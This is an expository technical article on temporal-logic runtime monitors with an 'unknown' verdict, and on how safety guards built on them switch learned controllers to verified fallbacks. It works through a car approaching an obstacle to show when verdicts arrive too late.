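# Temporal-logic monitors with an "unknown" verdict as safety guards for learned controllers

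## What a temporal-logic monitor reports and how a guard uses it

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the record of a running system against a written rule. Many of these rules concern order and timing, for example that the gap to the car ahead stays above 2 metres, or that every request gets an answer within 3 seconds. Engineers often write them in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The monitor reports true, false or unknown. A guard combines a monitor with a switch or gate that acts on the verdict. It can take control from a neural network, or stop an action that a language-model agent has proposed.

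Learned controllers need guards because nobody has verified their actions in advance. These controllers are neural networks that steer a machine or handle its perception, and language-model agents. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal verification runs into severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply it directly to large general-purpose networks. They argue that good benchmark scores don't make up for this, because a system can still break its limits when conditions change, even if the model inside it scores well. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a timing problem as well. The software that runs neural networks is designed for a fast average response, so its delays vary considerably from one moment to the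 next.

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, contrasts monitoring with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system and needs a precise model to do so. A monitor checks only one execution, which is a much smaller task and can be done on a black box. However, a run without violations proves little about the next one. A guard also has to act during the run, before all the evidence exists.

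### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

The full record of a run over time is its trace. At any moment the monitor has only a prefix, the part observed so far. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, describes traces that go on for ever, one state per step. Its main operators read as follows:

- "always p", written G p: p holds now and at every later step.
- "eventually p", written F p: p holds now or at some later step.
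- "p until q", written p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

Until is the basic one. "Eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never comes.

These definitions speak of infinite traces and a monitor never has one. Several older versions of the logic dealt with this by forcing a true or false out of whatever finite piece was available. In 2006 Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed a third value instead. Given a prefix and a rule, the verdict is

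- true, if every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the rule;
- false, if no continuation satisfies it;
- unknown, in all other cases.

Bauer and colleagues, who write the "unknown" verdict as "?" and call it inconclusive, illustrate the definition with a known problem in C++. A program sets up its static objects before its main routine starts, in an order that the language does not fix. A thread that starts during this phase may rely on a lock that does not exist yet. The rule "no spawn until init" therefore forbids new threads before initialisation has finished. The monitor for this rule has three states. It starts in "unknown" and stays there while neither event occurs. A spawn without init moves it to "false", an init moves it to "true", and it never leaves either of those states. A monitor with only two values would have to return "true" or "false" before either event occurred,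 so it would either report a violation in a program that has done nothing wrong or pass one that may still break the rule.

The general construction follows the same idea. Software translates the rule and its negation into two automata, then removes every state from which no accepting infinite run is possible. Both automata read the prefix. The verdict is true if the automaton for the negation has no state left to move to, because no continuation can then violate the rule. It is false if this happens to the automaton for the rule, and unknown while both can continue. In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the rule, but for a standard collection of specification patterns from software practice, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

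*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) states two requirements that this semantics meets. Impartiality forbids a verdict of true or false while some continuation could still overturn it. Anticipation requires the verdict as soon as all continuations give the same one. Both are valuable in a guard because they ensure that a "false" verdict is final and comes as early as the observations allow.

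"Every continuation" means every sequence of events one can write down, including physically impossible ones. For example, the definition allows a car at motorway speed to be standing still at the next sample. A monitor that also had a model of the system could rule out such continuations, which would eliminate some unknown verdicts. The braking example further on takes this approach.

### Rules that stay unknown

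For the rule "every request is eventually granted", or G (request implies F grant), the three-valued verdict is always unknown, because no finite observation can confirm or refute the rule. Any prefix, however long, can be followed by grants at every step, which satisfies the rule, or by a request that is never granted, which violates it.

Simpler rules can reach only one of the two definite verdicts. "Always p" becomes false at the first step without p, but it can never become true, because the next step might break it. A system that obeys such a safety rule perfectly therefore produces only unknown verdicts, and a guard that treated each one as an alarm would never let the learned controller act.

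Bauer and colleagues thought a permanent "?" was too uninformative for such common rules, so they split it into two verdicts. Their four-valued logic, RV-LTL, leaves true and false unchanged. Where the three-valued verdict is unknown, the monitor reports "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on whether the rule would hold if the run stopped there. An "eventually" that has not yet happened would then count as false, and an "always" that has not been broken would count as true. The request rule is presumably true after a prefix with no open request and presumably false otherwise.

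The refinement is useful, but "presumably" does not refer to a probability. A request gives "presumably false" whether it has waited one step or an hour. The C++ program also gives "presumably false" in its first moments, because the init that its rule requires has not happened yet. Since every normal request gets this verdict until it is granted, a guard that intervened on it would interrupt routine operation. But if the guard ignored the verdict, it would fail to react to a system that had stopped granting requests. RV-LTL in effect records open obligations, without a deadline for meeting them.

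### Signal temporal logic and its horizon

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds deadlines, and it works on real-valued signals such as distances, speeds and temperatures. Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *MSTLO*, a paper on a software library for monitoring such rules, give the grammar in one line:

φ ::= true | μ(x) < c | not φ | φ and ψ | φ U[a,b] ψ

Here μ is a function of the signal x, and c is a constant. The second part of an "until" must come true within the interval [a,b], counted from the moment of evaluation. The other operators are derived as in LTL. F[a,b] φ holds at time t if φ holds at some time between t+a and t+b, and G[a,b] φ holds if φ holds at every time in that range. An example from the same paper requires that, within the next 100 minutes, whenever the temperature exceeds 100 degrees, it falls below 90 within 5 minutes.

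STL has a second semantics, which replaces true and false with a number called robustness. The sign of the number tells whether the signal satisfies the formula, and its size tells by how much. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, define it piece by piece, writing the basic predicates as f(x) > 0:

- For f(x) > 0, the robustness at time t is the value f(x(t)).
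- For "not φ", it is the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- For "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two values.
- For G[a,b] φ, it is the minimum of φ's robustness over the interval.
- For F[a,b] φ, it is the maximum over the interval.

Suppose a car's gap, sampled once a second, is 6, 4.5, 2.6, 3.1 and 5 metres. For the rule G[0,4] (gap > 2), the margins are 4, 2.5, 0.6, 1.1 and 3 metres. "Always" takes the minimum, so the robustness is 0.6 metres. For F[0,4] (gap > 5), the margins are 1, −0.5, −2.4, −1.9 and 0 metres. "Eventually" takes the maximum, so the robustness is 1 metre. "Until" combines the two operations. In continuous time, the minimum and maximum become an infimum and a supremum.

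Conventions differ on a value of exactly zero. Deshmukh and colleagues count it as satisfaction, while *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) states only that a positive value implies satisfaction. The size of the value can also be hard to interpret. If a rule mixes metres with degrees, the minimum compares unlike quantities unless somebody has scaled them first.

Bounded intervals change what a monitor can promise. The horizon of a formula is the longest stretch of future signal that anyone needs in order to decide it, and a short recursion computes it:

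- A predicate has horizon 0.
- "Not φ" has the horizon of φ.
- "φ and ψ" has the larger of the two horizons, and so do "or" and "implies".
- G[a,b] φ and F[a,b] φ have horizon b plus the horizon of φ.
- φ U[a,b] ψ has horizon b plus the larger of the two.

With deadlines, the request rule becomes G[0,10] (request implies F[0,3] grant), which means that every request during the next 10 seconds gets a grant within 3 seconds. The inner F[0,3] grant has horizon 3 and the predicate "request" has horizon 0, so the implication has horizon 3. The outer operator adds 10, for a total of 13. Deshmukh and colleagues run the calculation from the top of the formula down, which also shows which samples each part needs. Here the monitor must check requests from second 0 to 10 and grants from second 0 to 13.

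The table follows one run of this rule, with a sample every second.

| Second | What the monitor reads | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | no request | unknown | a later request may go unanswered |
| 4 and 5 | request at 4, no grant | unknown | the grant has until second 7 |
| 6 | grant | unknown | new requests may come up to second 10 |
| 7 to 9 | no request | unknown | second 10 is still open |
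| 10 to 12 | request at 10, no grant | unknown | the grant has until second 13 |
| 13 | no grant | false | the last deadline has passed |

If a grant had arrived at second 12, the verdict would have become true then. Other runs are decided sooner. A request at second 0 with no grant by second 3 makes the rule false at second 3, whatever follows. The earliest possible "true" comes at second 10, because a request at that second still counts. Every run is decided by second 13, because the formula's truth depends only on the samples from 0 to 13. Once the prefix contains them all, every continuation gives the same result, so the verdict can no longer be "unknown".

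That argument holds only if every sample arrives with a reliable value. It also doesn't guarantee that the verdict comes soon enough to be useful. The temperature rule above, for example, has a horizon of 105 minutes. This horizon is a worst case. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) treats the sum of nested upper bounds as an upper estimate of the true horizon, and the two can differ. For example, G[0,10] (p or not p) needs no samples, though the recursion gives a horizon of 10.

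Thomsen and colleagues offer three monitoring modes. The delayed mode reports nothing until the horizon has passed, and the eager mode reports "false" as soon as a violation settles the verdict. The third mode reports the robustness interval, the range of robustness values still possible given the prefix. Thomsen and colleagues leave out unbounded operators because these never produce a verdict in the delayed mode. They suggest using a large finite bound instead, though a larger bound means a longer wait for "true".

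A guard usually runs for hours, so it evaluates the rule afresh from every new sample. At second 50, the window that opened at second 37 has just closed, but the windows that opened after it may all still be open. Deadlines therefore guarantee that each evaluation ends in true or false, but the one that starts at the current sample may still be "unknown".

### From a verdict to an action

A monitor's verdict has no effect until something acts on it, usually through the Simplex architecture, which goes back to the computer scientist Lui Sha. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" as describing a design that switches between a high-assurance control subsystem and a high-performance one, so that the whole system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

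Sorting a list is a simple example of the idea. A fast but unproven program sorts the list, and a check confirms that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow, proven program sorts the list instead. The output is then correct no matter how bad the fast program is, because the check is complete before anybody uses the result. For a moving machine, the check is about what will happen next, so it cannot give the same certainty.

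For a machine, the arrangement has four parts. The learned controller proposes an action at each step. The monitor examines the state of the system and sometimes the proposed action. The switch sends the motors either that action or a command from the fallback, a simpler controller that engineers have been able to verify. Nesti and colleagues, who treat the monitor and switch as one component, built this arrangement for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to keep balanced upright. Their learned controller was a small neural network with 128 hidden neurons, and their fallback was a textbook linear controller.

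Every 2 milliseconds the monitor computes a single index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. The index is 0 at perfect balance, and the researchers estimate that the fallback can still bring the pendulum upright while the index is below 1. When the index reaches 1, the switch gives control to the fallback. It returns control to the network only once the index has dropped below 0.1, and the gap between the thresholds stops the controllers from alternating rapidly. When the team gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

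One weakness of the design is that a single bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the estimated region to a point beyond rescue before the next check. To prevent this, the monitor should test the predicted next state instead of the current one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but left the test out because computing time was tight, their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never appeared in extensive experiments. That seems a reasonable risk for a pendulum, but for a vehicle the safety argument would rest on an untested assumption where it needs a proof.

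According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), a full safety case for such a system needs evidence that the decision module detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system within the relevant safe set. It also needs an analysis of everything the two controllers share, such as sensors, power, processors and memory. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicating a component gives little protection against design faults, which learned components often have in common. A fallback of a different kind avoids some of these faults, but it does not protect against the blinding of a camera that both controllers use.

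The pattern has since been applied well beyond pendulums. *GURU* (2026) notes its use in flight control and spacecraft, and applies it to a hierarchy of learned agents for engineering work, with validated solvers and similar algorithms as the verified tier and a rules engine as the decision module. If an agent's guard has no second controller, the fallback can simply be not to carry out the action.

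In the pendulum example, the test checks whether the index is below the threshold, so it has two outcomes. A temporal-logic monitor in the same place can also return "unknown", and the designer has to decide what the guard does then. A guard with no usable verdict can block the action (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Neither is safe in general. Blocking on every "unknown" would shut down every healthy run of a safety rule, as shown above, and allowing every action would let a broken sensor disable the guard. A sensible choice depends on why the verdict is unknown.

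### Four reasons for an unknown verdict

Often the verdict is unknown because the events that will decide the rule have not happened yet. The prefix is complete and accurate and the monitor works, so this kind of unknown does not indicate a fault. It is the only kind that the three-valued definition describes. If the rule's intervals are bounded, the verdict is settled by the horizon at the latest, so waiting resolves the unknown if the system can wait that long.

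A missing or doubtful observation can also leave the verdict unknown. Suppose that in the request rule a request comes at second 4 and the sample for second 6 never arrives. If the monitor sees no grant at seconds 4, 5 and 7, the verdict depends on whether the lost sample contained a grant. Unless another request goes unanswered, the verdict is still unknown at second 13 and will stay unknown. If the monitor had seen a grant at second 7, the lost sample would not have mattered. Values that do arrive may be too imprecise to decide whether a rule holds. *Uncertainty in runtime verification*, a survey by Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), gives the example of a thermometer that reads 20 degrees with an error of half a degree either way, under a rule that depends on whether the temperature is above 20.

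An unnoticed loss does more damage because it produces a definite but wrong verdict. If a grant is missing from the record without a marker, the monitor reports a violation that never happened, and if a request is missing, it can overlook a real violation. Zheng and colleagues therefore want components to report "unknown" or degraded status when observations fail, rather than pass on a doubtful value as fact. Some monitors also distinguish uncertainty about lost events from uncertainty about how the run will continue. The survey describes work by Joshi and colleagues that adds a fifth value, "?", to the four of RV-LTL for cases where an event is known to be lost. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring Under Uncertainties and Assumptions* lets engineers declare assumptions about the run, which can make a verdict more precise even when an input is vague or missing.

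Some monitors predict the rest of the signal and judge the prediction, because a verdict at second 13 is of little use if the collision comes at second 5. A prediction that reflects its uncertainty gives a range. If the predicted gap in 4 seconds' time is between 1.5 and 3 metres and the limit is 2, the verdict is still unknown. A monitor can avoid the range by using only the most likely future, but Deshmukh and colleagues caution that a value that relies on a predictor cannot be formally trusted while the data are incomplete. Another option is to include probability in the rule. In an example that Taleb and colleagues report, a drone's altitude is itself uncertain, so the rule "altitude above 3" becomes "the probability of an altitude above 3 is at least 0.99". This rule has a definite answer, but the answer depends on the quality of the probability model and the choice of 0.99 as the threshold.

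Finally, the monitor may not have answered in time, so the switch had to act without a verdict that the logic might well have given. Computation time varies greatly with the rule and the kind of answer. In a benchmark by Thomsen and colleagues on a laptop, an "until" rule with a window of 1,000 seconds took about 1.1 microseconds per sample in the eager mode and about 2,700 microseconds when computing robustness intervals. The second time is longer than the 2 milliseconds between checks of the pendulum, which has a different, smaller onboard computer.

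*Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) discusses programs with real-time limits in which a control mechanism deliberately disables the monitor to save time. The events it misses leave gaps in the trace, which Bartocci and Grosu fill in with a statistical model of the program's behaviour. A late monitor can thus become one with missing observations, and its later verdicts may also be less reliable.

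The learned controller can also be late. In the pendulum, the slowest round trip through the neural network took 3.98 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control period. The monitor therefore checks whether the network's output is fresh, so that a missed deadline can also trigger the fallback. The monitor itself needs a similar check from outside, for instance a timer in the switch, because it cannot report a stall once it has stopped running.

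## A minimum-gap rule checked while the car is still driving

A learned controller drives a car at a constant 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. The rule requires the gap to stay at least 2 metres for the next 4 seconds, written G[0,4](gap ≥ 2). The sensor measures gaps from 0 to 100 metres every half second, starting at second 0, and for now its readings are exact. If nothing changes, the gap shrinks to 2 metres at 2.8 seconds and the car hits the obstacle at 3.0 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, but they are enough to test whether a standard STL monitor gives its verdict early enough for a guard to act.

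### Computing the robustness interval

The monitor of Deshmukh and colleagues reports a robustness interval, which extends from the greatest lower bound to the least upper bound of the robustness over all continuations of the prefix. Nobody can list all the continuations, so the monitor uses a recursion. It resembles the one for ordinary robustness, but with pairs of numbers:

- For a predicate f(x) > 0 whose sample has arrived, both ends of the interval equal f(x). If the sample is still missing, the ends are the lowest and highest values that f can take at all.
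- For "not φ", the two ends change places and signs.
- For "φ and ψ", the lower end is the smaller of the two lower ends, and the upper end is the smaller of the two upper ends.
- G[a,b] φ takes the minimum of all the lower ends in the time range and the minimum of all the upper ends. F[a,b] φ takes the two maxima.

At 2.5 seconds the monitor has six of the nine samples it needs. The gaps are 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 metres, so the margins over the limit are 28, 23, 18, 13, 8 and 3 metres. The samples for 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 seconds are missing. Their gaps could be anything from 0 to 100 metres, so each of their margins lies in the interval [−2, 98]. The smallest lower end is −2 and the smallest upper end is 3, so the result is [−2, 3].

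An interval above zero means the rule is true whatever happens next, and an interval below zero means it is false. If the interval straddles zero, as it does here, the verdict is unknown because some continuations satisfy the rule and others violate it. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls this kind of monitor classic.

The recursion yields exactly the interval in the definition for the gap rule, but not for a formula that uses the same missing value twice, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that it always does. One example is "x > 0 or not x > 0", with x unseen and between −10 and 10. The robustness is the larger of x and −x, which is never negative, so the true interval is [0, 10]. The recursion treats the two halves as unrelated and returns [−10, 10]. This kind of error makes the interval too wide, never too narrow, so it can cause an unnecessary "unknown"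 but not a wrong "true" or "false".

### Which samples the monitor keeps

Recomputing everything at each new sample would be slow and would require storing the whole signal. The algorithm arranges the formula as a tree, with the predicates as leaves and the outermost operator as the root, and gives every node a queue of intervals. The top-down horizon calculation described earlier gives the range of times for which each node's value matters. Samples outside these ranges never enter a queue. When a sample falls inside them, the monitor replaces the widest possible interval at its leaf with a single point, then updates the nodes above until the change no longer has any effect.

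To evaluate "always" and "eventually", the monitor computes the minimum or maximum over a moving window, using a method by Daniel Lemire that Deshmukh and colleagues adapted. For the minimum, the monitor can delete every older value that is at least as large as a new one, because the older value will leave the window first and can't be the minimum again. As the car approaches the obstacle, each gap is smaller than the one before, so the monitor keeps only the latest. If the gap then widened, the monitor would have to keep the smallest value until it left the window, along with the larger ones that followed. It keeps separate lists for the lower and upper ends of the intervals.

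In the paper's worked example, the interval at the root shrinks to the single value −2 while part of the signal is still missing, and the rule is false from then on.

Some rules without deadlines also need only a fixed amount of memory. The monitor stores the smallest value of p so far for "always p" and two intervals for "p until q". It stores nothing for "always eventually p", because the result equals the value of p at the newest sample. That result makes sense only if one treats the run as ending at that sample, since the rule would stay unknown forever over all possible continuations. It is therefore closer to the "presumably true" and "presumably false" of RV-LTL than to a final verdict.

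### What early verdicts saved in simulation

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the monitor on simulations, where an early verdict lets engineers stop a run and save computing time. Their first case was an industrial model of a diesel engine's air system, which has more than 3,000 blocks and takes about five seconds to simulate one second of engine operation. One rule limited how far a signal could overshoot, and another required it to settle within a deadline after a large swing. The team ran 1,000 simulations for each of five parameter settings across the two rules. Each batch of 1,000 took about 33.4 hours without early stopping.

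In the best batch, the monitor stopped 801 of the 1,000 runs early and cut the running time by 22 per cent, to 26.2 hours. In three other batches it cut the time by 19, 8 and 8 per cent. For the fifth, the researchers chose parameters that forced the monitor to read every signal to the end, so it saved no time and added less than 0.2 per cent to the run.

The second case was CPSGrader, a tool that marks student programs for a simulated robot in an online course. It checks each program for typical faults, such as a robot that keeps bumping into something for 5 seconds. Nine tests each covered 1,451 to 1,778 traces, and the savings ranged from almost nothing to 24 per cent.

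The paper's summary reports savings of 10 to 20 per cent in a majority of experiments, with an overhead below 1 per cent. Its tables show savings above 10 per cent in only six of the fourteen experiments (two with the engine and four with the grader). In one grader test, "what_hill", the monitor used about 25 minutes of computation to save 6 minutes of simulation. Even there, it was about 13 times faster than a simple monitor that recomputes everything at each step, and in the other eight tests it was roughly 45 to 84 times faster.

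The monitor shortens simulations in most cases, and a "false" verdict that arrives only at the moment of a simulated crash still saves the rest of the run. On the road, the verdict has to arrive early enough for the fallback to prevent the crash.

### Unknown until it is too late

Suppose the car's fallback is to brake at 5 m/s² with no delay. From 10 m/s, the car needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. The table shows what the monitor reports at each sample and what would happen if the fallback took over at that moment.

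| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Robustness interval (m) | Verdict | Result of braking from now on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | [−2, 28] | unknown | stops with 20 m left |
| 0.5 | 25 | [−2, 23] | unknown | stops with 15 m left |
| 1.0 | 20 | [−2, 18] | unknown | stops with 10 m left |
| 1.5 | 15 | [−2, 13] | unknown | stops with 5 m left |
| 2.0 | 10 | [−2, 8] | unknown | stops just as it touches the obstacle |
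| 2.5 | 5 | [−2, 3] | unknown | hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s |
| 3.0 | 0 | [−2, −2] | false | has already hit it at 10 m/s |

To stop with 2 metres to spare, the car has to start braking at a gap of 12 metres, which it reaches at 1.8 seconds. After that, this fallback cannot prevent a violation. The monitor still reports "unknown" at 2.0 and 2.5 seconds, and reports "false" only on impact, so a guard that waits for "false" acts 1.2 seconds too late. Sampling faster would hardly help, because even at a hundred samples a second the verdict would come just after 2.8 seconds, a second after the last moment when braking could have prevented the violation.

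A guard that falls back on every "unknown" would not work either, because safe runs also produce that verdict. For a car that follows another at a steady, safe 30 metres, the interval is [−2, 28] until 3.5 seconds and becomes [28, 28] only at 4.0, when newer windows are already open. The guard would take over at second 0 and never return control.

Like the three verdicts, the interval is not enough to determine when the guard should brake. Its lower end stays at −2 until the window closes, whether the car is parked or speeding. Its upper end is the smallest margin so far, and a guard could step in when it falls below some limit. With half-second samples, a limit of 15 metres would work here, because the guard would brake at 1.5 seconds, when the margin is 13 metres. But at 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop, so the same limit would be far too low. The right limit depends on the car's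 speed and brakes, which are not part of the rule.

The monitor also considers physically impossible continuations, such as a gap that jumps from 5 metres to 100 in half a second. A guard that accounts for the car's braking can rule these out. The next section describes a switching rule that does this.

### Rewriting the rule about the past

Another way to avoid "unknown" is to write rules about the past. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) calls past-time formulas a natural choice for online monitoring, because they depend only on a finite history and need no prediction. The past-time counterpart of "always" is "historically", written H. For the car, H[0,4](gap ≥ 2) means that the gap has been at least 2 metres throughout the last 4 seconds. Once the monitor has 4 seconds of history, it gives a definite verdict at every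 new sample.

*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a monitoring library for robots and similar machines that can translate bounded future rules into this form. One example is the rule that a request must lead to a grant within 5 time units. After translation, the rule is that if there was a request exactly 5 units ago, there has been a grant in the last 5 units. The rule is evaluated at time t+h instead of time t, where h is the horizon, because all the necessary inputs are available by then.

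Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) do the same for a more expressive language in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*. They replace the reference time t with t−d throughout the formula, where d is at least as long as the formula's look-ahead. They prove that the new formula holds at t+d exactly when the original holds at t. One of their rules requires a signal to settle within 10 time units of an event and then stay settled for 8. The new version gives its verdict on the event 18 units later.

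The translation therefore only postpones the verdict and adds no evidence. For the window that opens at second 0, the translated rule produces a verdict at second 4, one second after the crash. If the car has already been driving for some time, the rule turns false at 3.0 seconds, because the collision then lies within the last 4 seconds, but this is no earlier than the interval monitor. At 2.5 seconds, half a second before impact, the translated rule is true. That verdict is correct, since the gap has been large enough so far, but a guard that took it as permission to continue would do worse than one that received "unknown".

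The delay does less harm for rules about responses. A missing grant does not count as a violation until the deadline has passed, so the translated request rule detects it as early as any monitor could without a prediction. Only the confirmation that a request was granted is late. A grant after 1 time unit already satisfies the request, but the translated rule does not confirm this until 5 time units have passed.

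Past-time rules are a good choice when the danger is already measurable, such as when the gap has become shorter than the stopping distance. But an engineer has to write such a rule separately, because no translation of G[0,4](gap ≥ 2) produces it.

### When the readings are wrong

Now suppose the sensor can be off by up to half a metre either way, and it reads 2.3 metres after the car has stopped. The true gap is between 1.8 and 2.8 metres, so the robustness is in [−0.2, 0.8] and the verdict is unknown. As with a lost sample, the verdict can stay unknown after the horizon has passed, even though every reading has arrived.

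Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022), in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, study this situation. They split the error of a sensor into two parts:

reading = true value + offset + noise

The offset is unknown but stays the same for all readings from one sensor, while the noise changes from reading to reading. Both stay within known limits, which manufacturers routinely print in data sheets. At each moment, the monitor checks the window that has just closed and reports true if every signal compatible with the readings satisfies the rule, false if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Finkbeiner and colleagues call a monitor exact if it always gives a verdict, is never wrong, and reports "inconclusive" only when the readings leave both outcomes open. The last condition excludes a monitor that always reports "inconclusive", which would meet the first two.

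An exact monitor encodes the error equation for each sample and the rule itself as a set of linear constraints. A solver then checks whether the constraints can hold if the rule is true, and whether they can hold if it is false. The verdict is inconclusive if both are possible and definite if only one is.

Treating the offset separately can settle cases that ordinary error bars leave open. In the paper's main example, a quantity has to stay between 2 and 5, and the offset and the noise are each at most 0.5 in either direction. Suppose the sensor reads 5.7 at one time and 1.6 at another. With a total error of up to 1, each reading could come from a permitted value. But for the first value to be 5 or less, the sensor must have read at least 0.7 too high. Noise accounts for at most 0.5 of that, so the offset must be at least +0.2. For the second value to be 2 or more, the sensor must have read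 at least 0.4 too low, so the offset can be at most +0.1. No offset meets both conditions, so the quantity was outside its limits at least once, although nobody can tell when. The paper prints the second reading as 2.6, but the two readings must differ by more than 4 to produce this contradiction.

The refinement makes no difference for the car's rule because that rule has only a lower limit. The offset that is most favourable for one sample is therefore most favourable for all of them, so the simple error bars already give the best possible verdict. The refinement would matter for a truck that has to stay between 2 and 5 metres behind another.

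A model of how the system moves can add constraints and make up for missing samples. In a second example, Finkbeiner and colleagues check that a value y stays at or above 0.2 over five time steps, with readings at only the first and the last. Both readings are 0.1, with an error of up to 1, so the readings alone cannot show whether y meets the requirement. But in the model, the state turns by 45 degrees at each step, apart from a small disturbance. After four steps y has almost exactly reversed its sign, so it cannot be at or above 0.2 at both ends, and the solver proves a violation. The model would have been enough to prove this without any readings.

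These checks take more computation than a recursion over intervals. A general solver took about 300 milliseconds for the five-step example, and a solver specialised in linear constraints took 9.4 milliseconds on a faster desktop processor. Both are fast enough for the car, which is sampled every half second, but too slow for the pendulum described earlier, which is checked every 2 milliseconds. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Finkbeiner and colleagues say that their proof of this relies on readings that carry no information, and that nobody would pay for such a sensor. They expect real-time use to be practical, though their evidence consists of small examples.

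Clocks can be wrong in the same way as distance sensors. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) applies the same error model to time stamps. An unknown constant delay replaces the offset, and varying jitter replaces the noise.

### Replacing "inconclusive" with a percentage

Errors also accumulate when a monitor calculates with its readings, for example when it adds up a robot's movements to find its position. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) shows why plain intervals do badly here. If x lies between −10 and 10, then x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −20 to 20. As with "x > 0 or not x > 0" above, the calculation ignores that both terms are the same quantity. The paper's method gives each error its own symbol so that related errors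 can cancel, and merges symbols where possible to keep memory use constant.

Its online monitor also avoids the verdict "inconclusive". The designer sets a percentage, and the monitor raises an alarm when more than that share of the possible range lies beyond the limit. In an example with a warehouse robot, the percentage is 65, and the robot's distance sensor has a constant calibration error of up to 0.9 and noise of up to 0.1. At two points, some of the robot's possible positions lie outside the permitted area, but they make up less than 65 per cent of the range, so the online monitor reports no violation. An offline check of the complete trace proves that the robot did leave the area, because no single calibration error could place it inside at both points. Finkbeiner and colleagues accept this loss of precision online because the more precise check has to store the equations for all past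 steps.

A guard's setting determines how far the system fails open. The percentage is the share of the range that lies below the limit, and it equals a probability only if all values in the range are equally likely. For the stopped car with a reading of 2.3 metres, 20 per cent of the range is below the limit, so a guard set to 65 per cent would do nothing. A guard set to zero would step in whenever any part of the range was below 2 metres, including many times when the true gap was large enough.

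## The same rule checked with a model of the car's braking

The interval monitor reported "unknown" until impact because it also allowed for physically impossible futures. A monitor with a model of the car can rule these out. The model takes the current state (here, the gap and the speed) and a command, and returns the state half a second later. The possible commands are accelerations from −5 m/s² (full braking) to +2 m/s².

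*Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach for STL, for rules with a single layer of temporal operators, such as "always" applied to a plain condition. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2025) extended it to nested rules, such as an "eventually" inside an "always".

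### Violated and feasible prefixes

Both papers sort prefixes by what the system can still do:

- A prefix is violated if no sequence of commands can still satisfy the rule.
- A prefix is feasible if at least one sequence can.

For G[0,4](gap ≥ 2), the monitor only has to check the case where the car brakes fully from now on, because no other braking sequence leaves a larger gap at any later moment. At 1.5 seconds the car is 15 metres from the obstacle and could stop within 10, so the prefix is feasible. At 2.0 seconds the gap is 10 metres, still well above the 2-metre limit, but even under full braking it would shrink to about 0.6 metres by second 3.5, so the prefix is violated. The interval monitor reached the same verdict one second later.

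Yu and colleagues also define a satisfied prefix, from which every possible sequence of commands fulfils the rule. A prefix that is feasible but not satisfied corresponds to "unknown" in the earlier sections, except that only futures the car could actually drive now count. The monitor of Han and colleagues reports "feasible" both when the rule is certain to hold and when it could still be broken.

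### How the monitor finds its answer

Searching through command sequences during the run could take too long, so both monitors do most of the computation before it starts. One example in Han and colleagues is a heated room with the rule G[0,10](F[0,5](20 ≤ temperature ≤ 25)), with times in minutes. At every minute from 0 to 10, the temperature must be between 20 and 25 or get there within 5 minutes.

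As with the interval monitor, software first arranges the rule as a syntax tree. Its only leaf is the temperature condition, which matters from minute 0 to minute 15. The monitor keeps a satisfaction vector for this leaf, with one entry for each of the 16 minutes. All entries start as "?", and each reading turns one of them into 1 (in range) or 0 (out of range).

The monitor then computes the nodes above the leaf. The "eventually" that starts at minute 3 is 1 as soon as one of the entries for minutes 3 to 8 is 1, and 0 if all six are 0. The "always" is 0 if any of its eleven "eventually" entries is 0, 1 if all of them are 1, and "?" otherwise. Han and colleagues prove that the leaf vectors contain all the past information needed to evaluate the rule, so the monitor can discard the temperatures. The earlier monitor stored only a list of the parts of the rule that were still open, which is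 too little for a nested rule because every minute adds a new obligation with its own deadline.

While the top of the tree is "?", the monitor needs the model. Before the run, software computes a feasible set for every minute and every vector that has not yet broken the rule. Each set contains the temperatures from which some heater setting can still satisfy the rule. The software starts at the last minute and works backwards, adding a temperature to the set if some command leads from it into the right feasible set one minute later. During the run, the monitor only checks whether the current temperature is in the stored set.

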